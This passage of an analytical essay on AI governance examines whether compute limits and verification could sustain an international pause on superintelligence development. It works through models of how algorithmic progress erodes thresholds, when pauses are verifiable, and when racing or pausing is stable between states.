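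The proposal depends on deep learning's need for large amounts of compute, which pessimists blame for the race. Scher and colleagues say that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier developers need thousands of them. They acknowledge a concern that the plan relies too heavily on a compute-intensive paradigm, and note that other paradigms would probably need far less compute. The agreement wouldn't hold if one of those succeeded.

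Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, a measure they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But it means monitoring people as well as hardware, and trying to control algorithms and talent, which are much harder to govern than chips.

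### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues need the research ban because better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given capability. They use a threefold gain a year, near the bottom of the range of published estimates. If a capability takes $C_0$ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of $a$ each year, it drops below a limit $L$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/L)}{\ln a}$$

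years. Take a capability that needs $10^{25}$ operations today and assume that chips don't improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Status under MIRI's limits | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | Banned | 67 years |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | 7 years |
| 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Monitored | 10 months |
| 6 | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | Monitored | 33 days |
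| 7 | $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ | Unmonitored | 11 days |

The capability is no longer covered by the ban after 2.1 years, or by the monitoring after 6.3 years. At the 60-fold yearly gain Scher estimated for developers catching up with existing models, those times would fall to about 7 and 20 months.

Officials could keep lowering the limits, but the limits would soon cover ordinary computers. Cutting the 16-chip allowance to a third each year would bring it down to a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

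The threefold trend might not continue under a ban, though. Researchers found many of the past improvements by running experiments on ever larger clusters, and Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a driver of algorithmic progress. Some improvements also work mainly at large scale. A limit on training would probably slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective, but nobody has measured by how much. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the switch to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

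A fixed compute threshold eventually stops keeping a particular capability out of everyone's hands. It can still restrain whoever is in front because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the most capable models will come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling continues to improve models. Compute limits are therefore better suited to restraining a race between leading companies than to preventing superintelligence indefinitely, which is what MIRI wants them to do.

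The EU's law requires the Commission to update its compute threshold as needed, for instance when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability, but raise it to keep the law focused on the leading developers.

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research, unlike a cap on the amount, gets looser as companies buy more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a company's compute quadruples every year. Under that assumption, a company that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path of development using an eighth of its compute for research, instead of the half it would originally have needed.

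Gan also lists what a regulator would have to observe under different rules. If a pause reserves all compute for serving customers, the regulator only has to verify that no chips are training or improving models. If a rule sets a minimum share of compute for safety research, someone has to decide what counts as safety research. If a rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, someone has to estimate that risk, which again means judging systems that nobody understands.

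### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Compute can weaken an agreement even if nobody invents anything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause capability research. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stood still. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The leader therefore has up to twelve months to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

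Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more hardware. The follower would catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same in both cases.

Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month. The chance that it stays hidden for $w$ months is $e^{-mw}$. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it gets away with cheating and 1 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time also gets 1, because the other country restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

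$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1\,(1 - e^{-mw}), \quad \text{so} \quad mw \ge 0.383.$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. Neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what each gains if both pause instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.056. The countries can then deter cheating only if the window $w$ is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the inspections needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than 1.5.

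| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Deterrence in the example is weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated at the minimum level of monitoring would still have a 68 percent chance of success. The example also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though the leader would still reach the final milestone first after its scheduled restart.

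Greater danger doesn't always make a pause easier to maintain, either. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not believable. The pause can hold only between month 6.1, when safety research has made the threat believable, and month 10.4, when the follower's window becomes too short.

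The model is more hopeful for anyone who wants to use compute as a control. The follower's catch-up time shrinks because the stock of chips grows. If an agreement froze that stock, the catch-up time would stay above twelve months and the pause in the main example would no longer run out of time. Chip manufacture is also among the easiest parts of the AI industry to monitor. But stopping production would cost far more than inspecting it, and Scher and colleagues propose to track new chips and let existing ones keep running. They mention that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding.

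### When countries would want to pause

Verification helps only countries that have some wish to stop. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, uses a simple model to show when this is wrong.

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by $C$. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires.

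The preprint's equations give the following payoffs to a state facing an equally capable rival when the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good ($C = 2$) and technological uncertainty is low ($\sigma = 0.1$).

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A state does slightly better by pausing than by racing if its rival pauses, but it does better by racing if its rival races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate risk. This holds for any $C$ between about 1.6 and 8.9. Outside that range, each state makes the same choice whatever its rival does, racing if $C$ is lower and pausing if it is higher.

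Pausing is easier when there is less to gain from winning. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, mutual pausing becomes stable once $C$ reaches about 0.8. A state that is behind needs a higher $C$ before it will pause. If its rival has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the weaker state will join a mutual pause only if $C$ is at least 2.8.

This model doesn't include compute, but compute matters in the middle range, where each state would pause if it could be sure that the other had. Inspectors who can count chips and check how they are used could provide that assurance, but they could provide much less if progress depended on a secret theory instead.

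The preprint argues that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. Its evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and official actions, including the American executive order that Trump later revoked. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its model also assumes that a state that pauses and then wins the race has made superintelligence completely safe, which most pessimists would reject.

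### Owners with reasons to resist

Pessimists can fairly reply that the spending that makes AI development visible also creates owners who lose money when it stops, and governments that see the hardware as a source of national power. In the example above, a state gains only 0.05, a twentieth of the value of winning, by joining a mutual pause instead of racing. If lost investment or political trouble at home outweighs that gain, mutual pausing is no longer stable. That condition is easy to meet, given how much the cloud companies are investing.

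Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up America's lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. The preprint quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute supported this argument against stopping by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

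Governments have so far used the concentrated chip supply mostly to compete. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which slows a rival without limiting American companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls encourage smuggling in the short run and a separate Chinese supply chain in the long run. A government that uses its control over chips against a rival may therefore have less control by the time both sides want an agreement. Sastry and colleagues also warn that companies could capture the regulator, and that central control over compute could help an oppressive government.

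A pause might cost AI companies less than these sums suggest, at least at first. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it can supply. Under MIRI's proposal, a company in this position could move chips from research to serving customers and might earn more for a while. Chip makers and data-centre builders would have more to lose, because their sales depend on growth.

Officials would have had no practical way to limit the work of a small team in a basement, even though it would have had no shareholders or lobbyists to resist them. Pessimists can therefore blame deep learning for the danger and rely on its hardware to contain it without contradicting themselves. The claim that a theory-led route would have been safer is harder to defend, because that route might have left governments with nothing to measure. Deep learning gives governments a means of control, but those in Europe,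 California and New York have so far used it to decide which developers must meet documentation and reporting requirements, not to limit development.
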